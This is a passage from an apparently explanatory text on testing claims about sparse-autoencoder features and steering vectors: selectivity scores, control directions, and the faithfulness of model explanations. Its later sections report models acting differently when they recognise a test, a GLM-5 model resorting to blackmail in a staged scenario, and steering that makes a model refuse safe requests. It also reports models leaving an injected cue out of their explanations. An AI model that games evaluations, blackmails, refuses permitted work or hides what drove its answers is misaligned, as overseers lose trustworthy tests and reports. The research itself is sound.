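If $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue latent keeps a value of 0.8, or 64% of the cue's squared length. With 100 varying directions, $u$ is 2 and the other latents together keep at most about 5% of the squared length of the varying part. With 400, $u$ is 4 and they keep less than 0.01%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs, where the surviving share is at most on the order of $K\log k/k$.

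The theorem explains how an SAE could keep "wait" and lose the rest even with the right directions in its dictionary. But it assumes that reasoning varies evenly in all directions and has no stable component. If reasoning had one, the same argument would predict that the SAE keeps it. The theorem also leaves out training, which determines the directions in a real dictionary. Ma and colleagues themselves present the theorem as motivation for their experiments.

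#### Steering with three candidates

Only one small experiment changed the latents themselves. Ma and colleagues took the three highest-ranked candidates in one layer of the larger Gemma 3 model and added each one's direction at twice its maximum activation. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7%, respectively. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it went from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Their abstract describes these changes as minimal, which fits the third latent but not the first, which lowered GPQA accuracy by 24 points. Because the experiment tested only one strength and no other directions for comparison, that drop could come from the size of the added vector, whatever the latents represent, so it doesn't support the claim that they represent reasoning.

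## When changing one feature changes many behaviours

Suppose an experimenter sets latent 417 to zero, and the share of bad essays that the model praises falls from 80% to 50%. The claim that the latent causes praise passes its 20-point test. But the answers have also become shorter and colder, and more of their corrections are wrong. These are off-target effects, which are changes in behaviours other than the one the claim names. What counts as off-target therefore depends on the claim's wording, and the colder tone would be the main effect if the claim were that the latent causes warm language.

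Praise did fall, so the result stands, but the side effects cast doubt on the name "flattery". An experimenter who had measured only length would have had equally good reason to call 417 a verbosity latent. This is why Lee and colleagues complain that non-specific features have an unclear role in the model.

### Broad causes, wrong labels and damage

Latent 417 might be a broad cause. The model may compute something like how much to please the user, and that quantity may affect praise, tone and length together. The original claim would then be true but incomplete. Alternatively, the label might be wrong. If the latent controls length, praise could fall only because a short answer has less room for compliments. Or the intervention might damage the model by pushing activations to values that the later layers did not receive in training, making the whole output worse.

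The experimenter can check for damage to the model by varying the strength of the change and reversing its sign. If a latent controls praise, pushing it one way should lower praise and pushing it the other way should raise it, starting at small strengths. Damage tends to grow in both directions and also appears in tasks unrelated to essays, such as arithmetic. A more direct check is to make an equally large change along an unrelated or random direction.

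Detecting a wrong label requires inputs on which the two candidate labels predict different results. For example, an experimenter can hold response length fixed by asking for a one-word verdict. If ablating the latent still changes the verdict from "good" to "poor", length doesn't explain the change. If the latent is a broad cause, its label should pass such checks and also predict effects that weren't used to choose the label. A latent for pleasing the user, for example, should affect how readily the model corrects a user who gets a date wrong.

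### Selectivity with four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues measured side effects using text in which they knew every concept. They used a grammar with random choices to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, and labelled each for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also vary how often two values, such as science and positive sentiment, occurred together in the training sentences.

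The researchers trained four types of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B: ReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs, SpADE and sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs). ReLU SAEs, which came before TopK SAEs, are trained with a penalty on the absolute values of feature activations. SpADE allows for concepts with more irregular shapes in activation space. SSAEs learn from the difference between the activations of two sentences.

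The latents looked well separated when judged by what activated them. Each concept was spread over several latents, and a classifier generally needed about ten to predict it well, but most latents helped to predict only one concept. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to be selective.

For each concept value, they chose the latent whose activation correlated best with it and set that latent to five times its highest activation in the training sentences. They then used classifiers at the model's final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a rise from 50% to 88% is a change of about 2.

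Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in the log-odds of value $j$ when the experimenter steers the latent chosen for value $i$. The two scores are

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ji}|},$$

where $j$ runs over the values of the other concepts. For science, the sums leave out news and fantasy, because a sentence that becomes more scientific ought to become less like those. Selectivity is high when a latent affects little besides its own concept. Independence is high when the latents for other concepts have little effect on this one. Both scores can exceed 1, and a selectivity of exactly 1 means that the off-target changes add up to as much as the intended change.

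Here is the calculation for latent 417, with invented results from steering it upwards:

| Behaviour | Before | After | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises a bad essay | 50% | 88% | +2.0 |
| Uses a warm tone | 50% | 73% | +1.0 |
| Writes over 200 words | 50% | 62% | +0.5 |
| Suggests a right correction | 80% | 75% | −0.3 |

The selectivity is $2.0/(1.0+0.5+0.3) \approx 1.1$. If the experimenter also measures how often the model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion and finds a change of +1.2, the selectivity drops to $2.0/3.0 \approx 0.67$, though the latent is the same. Testing more behaviours can never raise the score, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both tested the same behaviours. The formula also gives agreement, which is closely related to flattery, the same weight as an unrelated behaviour.

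To calculate independence, the experimenter steers the latents chosen for tone, length and accuracy and measures the change in praise each time. If praise changes by 1.6, 0.2 and 0.2, its independence is $2.0/2.0 = 1$. Most of the denominator comes from the tone latent, which affects praise almost as strongly as latent 417 does.

Mueller and colleagues report the following scores for SAEs trained on sentences in which science and positive sentiment were weakly correlated (0.1). Each cell gives the mean score, with the best in brackets.

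| SAE | Pythia selectivity | Pythia independence | Gemma selectivity | Gemma independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.24 (0.49) |
| TopK | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.43 (0.65) |
| SSAE | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.50 (1.67) |

The four concepts have eleven values in total, so each sum has seven to nine terms. With eight terms, a selectivity of 0.29 means that the average off-target change is 43% as large as the intended one, and a selectivity of 0.84 means that it is about 15% as large. Mueller and colleagues take the best scores as a sign that each type of SAE recovers at least one concept selectively. That interpretation is generous for the ReLU SAEs, whose best selectivity in either model was below 0.4.

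Correlated training sentences don't explain the side effects. When science and positive sentiment were strongly correlated (0.9), the mean selectivity of the TopK SAE fell to 0.53 in Pythia but rose to 0.67 in Gemma. A poor choice of latents doesn't explain them either. Arad and colleagues had found that the latents that detect a concept are rarely the ones that influence the output, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with latents chosen by attribution. The effects were much larger, but selectivity was slightly lower.

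#### Effects that add up

Perhaps latents have side effects because they interfere with one another. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects:

$$\Delta_i(\text{both}) = \Delta_i(\text{first alone}) + \Delta_i(\text{second alone}).$$

The prediction explained almost all of the variation, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00. The paper concludes that the latents act on separate subspaces (sets of directions), but that each still affects unrelated concepts.

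The two findings are compatible. Suppose the science latent adds 2 to the log-odds of science and 1 to the log-odds of positive sentiment, while the sentiment latent adds 3 to the log-odds of positive sentiment. Steering both adds 4 to the log-odds of positive sentiment, as predicted by summing their separate effects, but the science latent is still not selective because it also changes sentiment. Researchers who want to show that a feature affects only one behaviour therefore have to measure the other behaviours.

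Additive effects are weaker evidence that latents occupy separate subspaces. If the rest of the model responds in proportion to the change, the effects of two latents will add up even if the latents have the same direction. The SSAEs and the classifiers both worked at the final layer, so little could have stopped the effects from adding up.

Some of the measured side effects could come from extreme latent values damaging the model's processing. All the selectivity scores were measured with a latent set to five times its maximum on the training sentences. Scores at lower strengths, and for unrelated directions, would show how much of the effect is specific to the latents.

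### Steering bias and refusal in 2024

Two studies from 2024 had already found off-target effects in chat models. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers steered each feature and gave the model multiple-choice questions about abortion, immigration and nine kinds of social bias, along with two tests of general and medical knowledge.

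Accuracy on the knowledge tests hardly fell when features were set to strengths between −5 and 5 on the study's scale. Outside that range, it fell sharply in both directions, as one would expect from damage to the model. But off-target effects also appeared within the range. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, though the feature wasn't necessarily active in text about age bias. The label is probably too narrow, since the unintended effect was larger than the intended one.

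Steering with a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, as the feature's label suggests. It also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while steering with the feature for immigration changed them by only 3.9%. A broad cause is plausible here, because opinions on the two subjects often go together in the text that models learn from. In a small additional experiment, changing the prompt had side effects comparable to those of steering, which also suggests that the model links the two subjects.

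In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found a latent that made Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more requests. They fixed this latent at a high value, 10 or 12, while the model answered.

| Percentage of prompts or questions | Unsteered | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
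| Safe prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) correct | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) correct | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

The two side effects probably have different explanations. The model may refuse safe prompts because the latent represents refusal in general, in which case the label "refusal of unsafe prompts" is too narrow. The loss of accuracy looks like damage to the model. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the answers to the knowledge and mathematics questions, so the model was trying to answer and getting more of them wrong. On MMLU, where each question has four options, the model had begun to favour option C.

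Amplifying a latent for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety, reduced accuracy by at least as much as amplifying a refusal latent did. This counts against the idea that a model must lose ability to become safer. Steering a refusal latent in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B also lowered MMLU accuracy, from 68% to 59%.

### Later measurements

These were early results, from 29 features in one model and a handful in two others. Later work measured more behaviours, though not always with SAE latents. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five ways of finding and applying a steering direction in three models, using 18 datasets that cover nine areas of behaviour. They define "entanglement" as the typical size of the change outside the area they were trying to improve:

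$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N} (y'_d - y_d)^2},$$

where $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering. Because this is an average, adding a dataset that steering doesn't affect lowers it, whereas an unaffected behaviour leaves selectivity unchanged.

Their standard procedure discards any setting that greatly alters the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions, which should remove the worst damage. All five methods still had substantial side effects. Scores for social behaviours, including sycophancy, fell by up to 76%. Steering against hallucination moved answers to political questions as much as 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering towards some apparently harmless traits can weaken a model's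 refusals.

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that steering SAE latents produced more off-target than on-target changes in a medical model's X-ray reports. The counting method may explain some of that excess. When the original report said only that nothing significant had changed and the steered one was more descriptive, each added detail could count as an off-target change, so a latent that merely made reports longer would score badly.

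Many comparisons of steering methods would miss changes in other behaviours. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, one common procedure raises the steering strength and scores the output for fluency, instruction-following and the presence of the intended concept. These scores can reveal damaged output, but a fluent answer whose political slant had also changed would pass.

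Steering one behaviour doesn't always affect others. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right, and flattering the user. For each behaviour, it computes a direction as the difference between average activations on contrasting examples. In three models and at two strengths, applying each direction changed its own behaviour with little or no effect on the other two. If praise and agreement can vary separately, and latent 417 changes both, then it is either a broad cause or a blend of two features, and the label "flattery" describes only part of its effect.

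### Whether a cause must be selective

One objection is that a cause need not be selective. Smoking causes lung cancer, heart disease and gum disease, and the heart disease is not evidence that smoking doesn't cause the cancer. A language model presumably also uses the same internal quantities for several purposes. Even the four concepts of Mueller and colleagues need not be separate inside a model. Their grammar could combine voice and domain freely, but the models had learned from ordinary text, where scientific writing uses the passive voice more than most writing does. A science latent that also promotes the passive might therefore reflect a real pattern that the model learned from that text.

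The objection is right that a latent with low selectivity can still be a cause. But calling latent 417 a broad cause makes a new claim, which must predict which other effects will appear. "Latent 417 makes the model try to please the user" predicts that ablation will reduce praise and agreement with mistaken opinions, make the tone colder, and leave arithmetic and spelling unchanged. If ablation makes the arithmetic much worse, the defender can't add "and arithmetic" to the list afterwards, for the same reason that nobody may choose the threshold after seeing the data. A broad claim with such a list is easier to refute than the narrow one because it makes predictions about more behaviours.

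Some features with broad effects would pass this test. Anthropic found that steering towards a feature for left-wing ideology reduced both anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers, as one would expect from its label. Steering towards "neutrality and impartiality" reduced all nine kinds of social bias. To pass, "gender bias awareness" would need a new name that correctly predicted its effects on kinds of bias that weren't used to choose the name. The political effects of steering against hallucination are harder to explain, since no single account of what such a direction represents would predict a shift to the right in one model and to the left in another.

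Researchers may be able to predict some of these side effects before they intervene. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 latents in each of four models and counted how many frequently active latents in a later layer changed their activation by more than a small threshold. Duan then tried to predict this count from properties that can be measured without steering, such as how many other latents have similar directions and how strongly the latent's direction favours particular tokens.

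The reasoning behind these predictors is that, for a small push of size $\alpha$ along $\mathbf{d}$, a later latent $u_j$ changes by about

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\,\nabla u_j \cdot \mathbf{d},$$

where $\nabla u_j$ is the direction in which $u_j$ rises fastest. A direction that overlaps with many of these gradients should disturb many later latents. The rank correlation between predicted and measured counts was 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B.

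Duan then ranked new latents by how cleanly he expected them to steer, using a score that also accounted for how consistent their effects were. In Llama, the latents with the best predicted scores disturbed about a quarter fewer later latents than those with the worst, relative to the size of their effect on the output. In Pythia, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The most useful predictor also varied from model to model. These forecasts cover how much else will change, but someone who claims that a feature is a broad cause has to predict which behaviours will change and in which direction.

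A causal claim about a feature can be true, and its side effects correctly listed, but the repair it suggests may still be a bad one. If latent 417 does make the model try to please people, ablating it will reduce false praise but also remove warmth that users want. Broad effects can also be useful. OpenAI's researchers linked a latent for provocative text to two separate faults, so a single change might fix both.

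## When an unrelated or random change has the same effect

Ablating latent 417 lowered the share of bad essays that the model praises from 80% to 50%, but some of those 30 points may come from general disturbance to the model. To find out how many, an experimenter can repeat the operation with a direction that doesn't carry the concept. This is a control intervention. If $\Delta$ is the change in the endpoint, then

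$$\text{specific effect} = \Delta(\text{target}) - \Delta(\text{control}).$$

If an equally large change along an unrelated direction lowers praise to 62%, the control accounts for 18 of the 30 points, leaving a specific effect of 12 points. With 400 essays in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the specific effect runs from about 5 to 19 points, treating the runs as independent samples. Setting the latent to zero therefore has a larger effect than the control, but the specific effect is smaller than the 20 points in the flattery claim. That claim still passes as worded, because it predicts only what happens when someone sets the latent to zero. A claim that flattery explains the drop should predict the specific effect.

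### What each control rules out

The weakest common control is a random direction of the same length. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 numbers, and a direction drawn at random in that space has a typical dot product of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$ with any given direction. It is almost perpendicular to the directions the model uses, so a push along it may have little effect even if a push along most meaningful directions would change the output. If the target direction has a larger effect than this control, that rules out only the hypothesis that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect.

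Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. An experimenter can therefore draw a control direction from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations and rescale it to the target's length. The control then points mostly where activations already vary, so the comparison tests whether any such direction would have the same effect.

A direction for an unrelated concept is usually a stricter control than a random one. If the flattery direction is the difference between average activations on flattering and blunt text, the control might be the difference between average activations on texts about cats and texts about dogs. This control tests whether any direction that represents a concept would change the amount of praise. One such direction isn't enough, because nobody knows in advance which concepts are unrelated inside the model.

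In the strictest of these controls, the experimenter keeps the texts and the fitting procedure but assigns the labels "flattering" and "blunt" at random. The labels then carry no information about flattery, so any effect of the resulting direction must come from the texts or the procedure. SAE training doesn't use labels, but researchers often use them to pick one latent out of thousands. The equivalent control is to repeat that selection with random labels and test the latent it picks.

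This order doesn't always hold. When the direction is a simple difference of two averages, scrambling the labels leaves only sampling noise with roughly the covariance of the activations, so the scrambled control is nearly the same as the geometry-matched one. The scrambled control becomes stricter when the experimenter fits the direction to something more specific than whole activations, such as the change that one sentence in the prompt produces.

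A single control direction may also be unusually strong or weak. If the target is no different from $k$ independently drawn controls, it has a $1/(k+1)$ chance of having the largest effect, so it takes 19 controls to bring that chance down to 5%.

### One vector, two verdicts

A function vector is a steering vector that gets a model to carry out a task, such as translating a word. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared two function vectors with vectors of the same length in other directions. One was for converting verbs from present to past tense in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and the other was for translating English to Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B.

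Each prompt contained ten examples of the task and a new word to convert. Shih and colleagues shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "dog" might be paired with the Spanish for "cat", and the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then added the function vector to the last token's activation at one layer. They had built the vector from prompts with correct examples by averaging the outputs of the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) most useful for the task.

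Shih and colleagues measured the outcome as the log-probability of the right answer minus that of an alternative answer. They scaled the gain so that 0 means no improvement and 1 means as much improvement as copying in the last token's activations from the correct prompt at every remaining layer. The table gives their results for 64 new prompts per model and shows how much the target's gain exceeded that of each comparison direction.

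| Direction added | Effect in Qwen | Target's excess | Effect in Llama | Target's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target task's vector | 0.544 | – | 0.824 | – |
| Random direction | 0.175 | +0.369 | −0.316 | +1.140 |
| Another task's vector | 0.665 | −0.121 | −0.028 | +0.852 |
| Average change from scrambled to correct prompt | 0.613 | −0.069 | 0.085 | +0.739 |
| The same change for the individual prompt | 0.612 | −0.068 | −0.101 | +0.925 |

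In Qwen, the conclusion depends on the choice of control. A comparison with only the random direction would suggest a specific effect, because the target vector was three times as effective, but the target had no advantage over another task's vector. The confidence intervals for those two vectors overlap heavily (0.38 to 0.72 for the target and 0.51 to 0.84 for the other task), so the other vector isn't clearly better either. Perhaps both vectors carry a general instruction to transform the last word in the prompt. The last two rows of the table are not pure controls, because the change from a scrambled to a correct prompt should carry information about the target task.

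The Llama vector has a much larger effect than any of the comparison directions. Its excess over the random direction is larger than its own effect because the random direction moved the model towards the wrong answer. This inflates the specific effect, and Shih and colleagues used only one random direction per model, so a different one might have moved the model towards the right answer. The excess of 0.852 over the other task's vector is better evidence of a specific effect.

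The contrast doesn't show that steering is more specific in Llama models than in Qwen models. The task, layer and strength also differed, and Shih and colleagues had chosen both settings because steering worked well there. Correcting the examples typically changed the activation at that layer by a length of 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama, but the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long. When shortened to those lengths, the vectors had effects of 0.007 and 0.017. A direction can therefore be specific, as in Llama, without reproducing anything the model does on its own.

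Shih and colleagues also describe an edit with a large specific effect. They trained a model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. At the token that recorded this bit, they edited 16 directions so that the activation represented the opposite value, but left the printed token unchanged. The model then computed the next state from the edited value on 80% of items in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% when they edited 16 random directions.

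However, a control edit can use the same number of directions and still be smaller. If the control was the same change projected onto 16 random directions out of 3,584, it had only about 7% of the original length. Shih and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test by keeping the edit fixed and changing the next move. The model's answer changed to match the new move, which would not have happened if the edit had merely favoured one answer.

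### Does an explanation use what caused the answer?

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tests a claim about the explanations a model gives after answering. Such an explanation might draw on whatever produced the answer, or the model might invent a plausible reason from the answer alone. Reading the explanation doesn't show which happened, because a model could use a cause without mentioning it.

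Eftekharizadeh created a known cause by adding a sentence to each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. This cue raised the rate at which three models chose X by 64 to 68 percentage points, from a baseline of about 22%. When asked why they had chosen X, the models credited the expert in 1.8% of explanations for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.4% for Llama 3.2 3B and 6.4% for Qwen3-8B.

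Eftekharizadeh next compared each prompt with a copy in which the expert named a different wrong option, X′, while the answer to be explained remained X. The measured outcome was the model's next-token probabilities just before the explanation began. An effect of 1 means an intervention moved these probabilities as far towards those of the X′ version as changing the cue itself would. Eftekharizadeh then collected three kinds of evidence that researchers often treat as proof of causal use, and ran a separate control for each.

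#### Attribution and transport

Attribution ranks the model's components by how much each one matters to the endpoint. If a few components account for most of the effect, they may matter for all text rather than carry the cue. The control is a random set of components of the same kind from the same layers. On one set of questions, the top components had 2.42 times the effect of the random ones. On an independent set, the ratio was 1.85, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had fixed beforehand, and the effect was small relative to its spread.

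The method can find a strong effect where there is one. In an earlier experiment with a different cue, 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as matched random components.

Transport is activation patching from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. It moved the endpoint by 0.194. A control that copied activations from a run in which the expert named X′ moved it by 0.189, so the specific effect is 0.005. Nearly all of the movement came from inserting activations from another run, whichever option the expert had named. The 0.194 shift alone is therefore weak evidence that the explanation depends on the cue in those activations.

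The problem arose partly because the copied activations had landed on the wrong tokens. Eftekharizadeh repeated the test with a neutral sentence of the same length as the cue, so that the positions matched. The difference between the two sources was then −0.0017, with a 95% interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

#### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

The third kind of evidence is a direction from which one can read off the cue. Eftekharizadeh modelled the activation for question $i$ and cued option $c$ as

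$$\mathbf{h}_{ic} = \boldsymbol{\alpha}_i + \boldsymbol{\beta}_c + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_{ic},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\alpha}_i$ belongs to the question and $\boldsymbol{\beta}_c$ to the option the expert names. Subtracting the X activation from the X′ activation for the same question removes $\boldsymbol{\alpha}_i$ and leaves

$$\mathbf{d}_i = \boldsymbol{\beta}_{X'} - \boldsymbol{\beta}_{X} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_i .$$

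Fitting many such differences by least squares gives an estimate of each $\boldsymbol{\beta}$. The cue direction for a pair of options is the difference between their two estimates, rescaled to length one. The estimates predicted the differences for new questions closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.97.

Eftekharizadeh intervened on the last token of the question prompt in two ways. Erasure removed the activation's component along the cue direction, and replacement set that component to its value when the expert named X′. One control was a random direction drawn from a distribution with the activations' covariance. The other was a direction fitted by the same procedure after Eftekharizadeh had scrambled the option labels separately for each question.

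A model passed if three conditions held for the same intervention and control. The interval for the cue direction's effect had to exclude zero. The ratio of the control's effect to the target's had to be below one half, even at the upper end of its 95% interval. The control's effect had to be within 0.10 of zero. Eftekharizadeh fixed these rules before looking at the test questions.

Qwen3-1.7B showed no effect for a control to reproduce. In Qwen3-8B, replacement had an effect of about 0.0001, or a hundredth of one percent of the effect of changing the cue, and the model failed the test. In Llama 3.2 3B, erasure had an effect of 0.0028, the largest in the study, and exceeded the geometry-matched control in each of three random draws. But the scrambled direction reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect, leaving roughly 0.0007 to 0.0011 that was specific to the cue's identity. A paper that reported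 only the geometry-matched control would have attributed the whole effect to the cue's identity, even though most of it had another source.

The fitting procedure may explain why the two controls give different results. The scrambled direction is still a weighted sum of the differences $\mathbf{d}_i$, each produced by swapping a real cue. The geometry-matched direction follows the variation among whole activations, much of which comes from differences between the questions. A scrambled direction thus contains no information about which option the expert named, but it may retain information about expert cues in general. This makes it a good control for the claim that the explanation depends on the option named, but possibly too strict for the looser claim that it depends on the cue at all.

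#### The size of the edit

Erasing two directions of equal length can change the activation by different amounts. Erasing a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length one changes the activation $\mathbf{h}$ by $|\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}|$, the size of $\mathbf{h}$'s component along $\mathbf{v}$. If latent 417 is strongly active and the activation has almost no component along a random control direction, ablating the latent will have a larger effect than ablating the control simply because it changes the activation more.

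Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the size of the edits. In Llama 3.2 3B, erasing the scrambled direction changed the activation by 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as erasing the cue direction, so a larger edit doesn't explain why the scrambled control had such a strong effect. The geometry-matched control's edit was about 1.9 times as large as the target's but had less effect. In Qwen3-8B, the erasure edits for both controls were larger than the target's, by up to 3.5 times, which may have exaggerated the controls' effects.

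The audit matters most for the one result that passed. Eftekharizadeh added a fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, after the other three. Replacement had an effect of 0.00047 (interval 0.00020 to 0.00075) and met all the conditions against both controls in all three draws. But the scrambled control's edit was only about 37% as large as the target's, and the geometry-matched control's was about 8% as large. If the effect were proportional to the size of the edit, regardless of direction, the controls would have had about 37% and 8% of the target's effect, both below the 50% limit. The model could therefore have passed without any specific effect, and Eftekharizadeh reports this explanation alongside the pass.

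Even if the edits were equal, passing the test wouldn't show that the explanation depends on which option the expert named. Switching the cue from X to X′ also makes the expert disagree with the answer the model has to explain, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

#### Why a failed control means only "not established"

Eftekharizadeh doesn't conclude that explanations ignore the cue. A failed control shows that one intervention, at one location and on one endpoint, didn't produce evidence that the cue is used. The cue could act through other directions, several tokens at once, or a representation that no single direction captures.

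There are also reasons to expect a small effect in this experiment even if the explanation uses the cue. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to read, to avoid searching for a layer where the intervention happened to work. This choice favours early layers, such as layer 2 in Llama 3.2 3B, where the cue is close to its literal form and the model may not yet be using it. The edit also changed only one token, and the sentence about the expert stayed in the prompt, where the model could still attend to it.

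"The explanation uses the cue somehow" has the same logical form as the vague flattery claim, so no failure could refute it, and the right verdict is "not established". A claim that names a place and a size can be refuted. For example, this result would refute a prediction that erasing this direction at layer 2 of Llama 3.2 3B has at least 1% of the effect of changing the cue, because the interval ends at 0.35%.

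### Steering against evaluation awareness

Some safety tests now rely on steering, so a missing or weak control could have practical consequences. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Anthropic has tried to remove this recognition by steering, and then checked whether the model behaves worse. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses an early case, the pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

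*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later system card (the report that Anthropic publishes with a model), apparently the one for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the card, steering against a vector for "Testing vs. Conversation" moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention less often that it was being tested. The other evaluation-awareness vectors and random controls had "substantially smaller effects on both dimensions", so by that comparison the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector has a specific effect.

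In *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*, Joseph Bloom's Model Transparency team at the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the approach on GLM-5, a large model with public weights. Smith describes the results in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news report about the team's post. The team gave GLM-5 a staged scenario in which it could resort to blackmail. They steered it with vectors for the difference between evaluation and deployment, and with control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to that difference. One pair differed only in whether a woman put a book on the bottom or top shelf.

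According to Smith, the bookshelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as one of the evaluation-awareness vectors did. Pushing towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while pushing towards "top shelf" led to none, and in that case the model often stated that it was in an evaluation. The effects didn't always grow steadily with steering strength. The team checked the steered model for serious damage using mathematics and tool-use tests, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation.

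The two reports would be compatible even if they had studied the same model. If Anthropic's random controls were randomly drawn directions, they were the weakest kind of control, and the institute's sentence pairs were a harder test. Similarly, the function vector in Qwen clearly outperformed a random direction but did not outperform a vector for another task. Anthropic's result also concerns the most effective of several evaluation-awareness vectors. If the researchers chose it after seeing the effects, a fair comparison would be with the most effective of an equal number of controls.

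An unrelated vector doesn't have to be neutral to serve as a control. Smith concludes that such vectors are unsuitable as a baseline because they have effects of their own, but the purpose of a control is to measure those effects, and a large one is a reason to doubt that the target's effect is specific. The bookshelf vector does show that a single unrelated vector shouldn't be used as a fixed zero point. Its sign is arbitrary, since nothing makes "top shelf" the natural counterpart of "deployment", and reversing it reverses the effect on blackmail. Depending on the sign chosen, subtracting that effect would make the target look either highly specific or not specific at all. A better comparison would use many sentence pairs, steer in both directions along each, and test whether the evaluation-awareness vector's effect lies outside the range of theirs.

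The bookshelf vector may also work by changing evaluation awareness. The model's remarks about being in an evaluation suggest this, and short artificial sentences about shelves may resemble test material. One could check by removing from the bookshelf vector whatever it shares with the evaluation-awareness vector and steering with the remainder. If the remainder still changed the rate of blackmail, the bookshelf vector would be acting at least partly through something other than evaluation awareness. According to Smith, the team thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of evaluations, but that claims based on steering need more work.

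The controls would be easier to interpret in a model with a known reaction to being tested. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model whose training included documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. A steering vector made the model act as if it were deployed. If a bookshelf vector removed the type hints, that would be evidence of an effect on evaluation awareness. If it changed other behaviour but left the type hints in place, it would be a disturbance.

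### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Controls can also test a whole dictionary of features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well an SAE would score if it had not learned its own directions. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they trained ordinary SAEs and three versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values. The first had a fixed random decoder, so its latents' directions never changed. The second had a fixed random encoder, the part of an SAE that largely determines which texts activate each latent. In the third, the decoder directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

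The scores below are the main comparison. Probing measures how well individual latents predict known concepts such as sentiment, and causal editing measures whether changing latents can precisely change the model's output about a given subject.

| Measure | Trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | +0.06 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 | +0.03 |
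| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | +0.03 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.01 |

A trained SAE scores 0.72 on causal editing, but partly random SAEs reach 0.73, so the trained SAE's score does not show that its directions match variables the model uses. The interpretability score of 0.90 does not show this either, because it measures only when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Even with a fixed random decoder, the encoder can learn to activate a latent on a recognisable kind of text, although the latent's direction is arbitrary.

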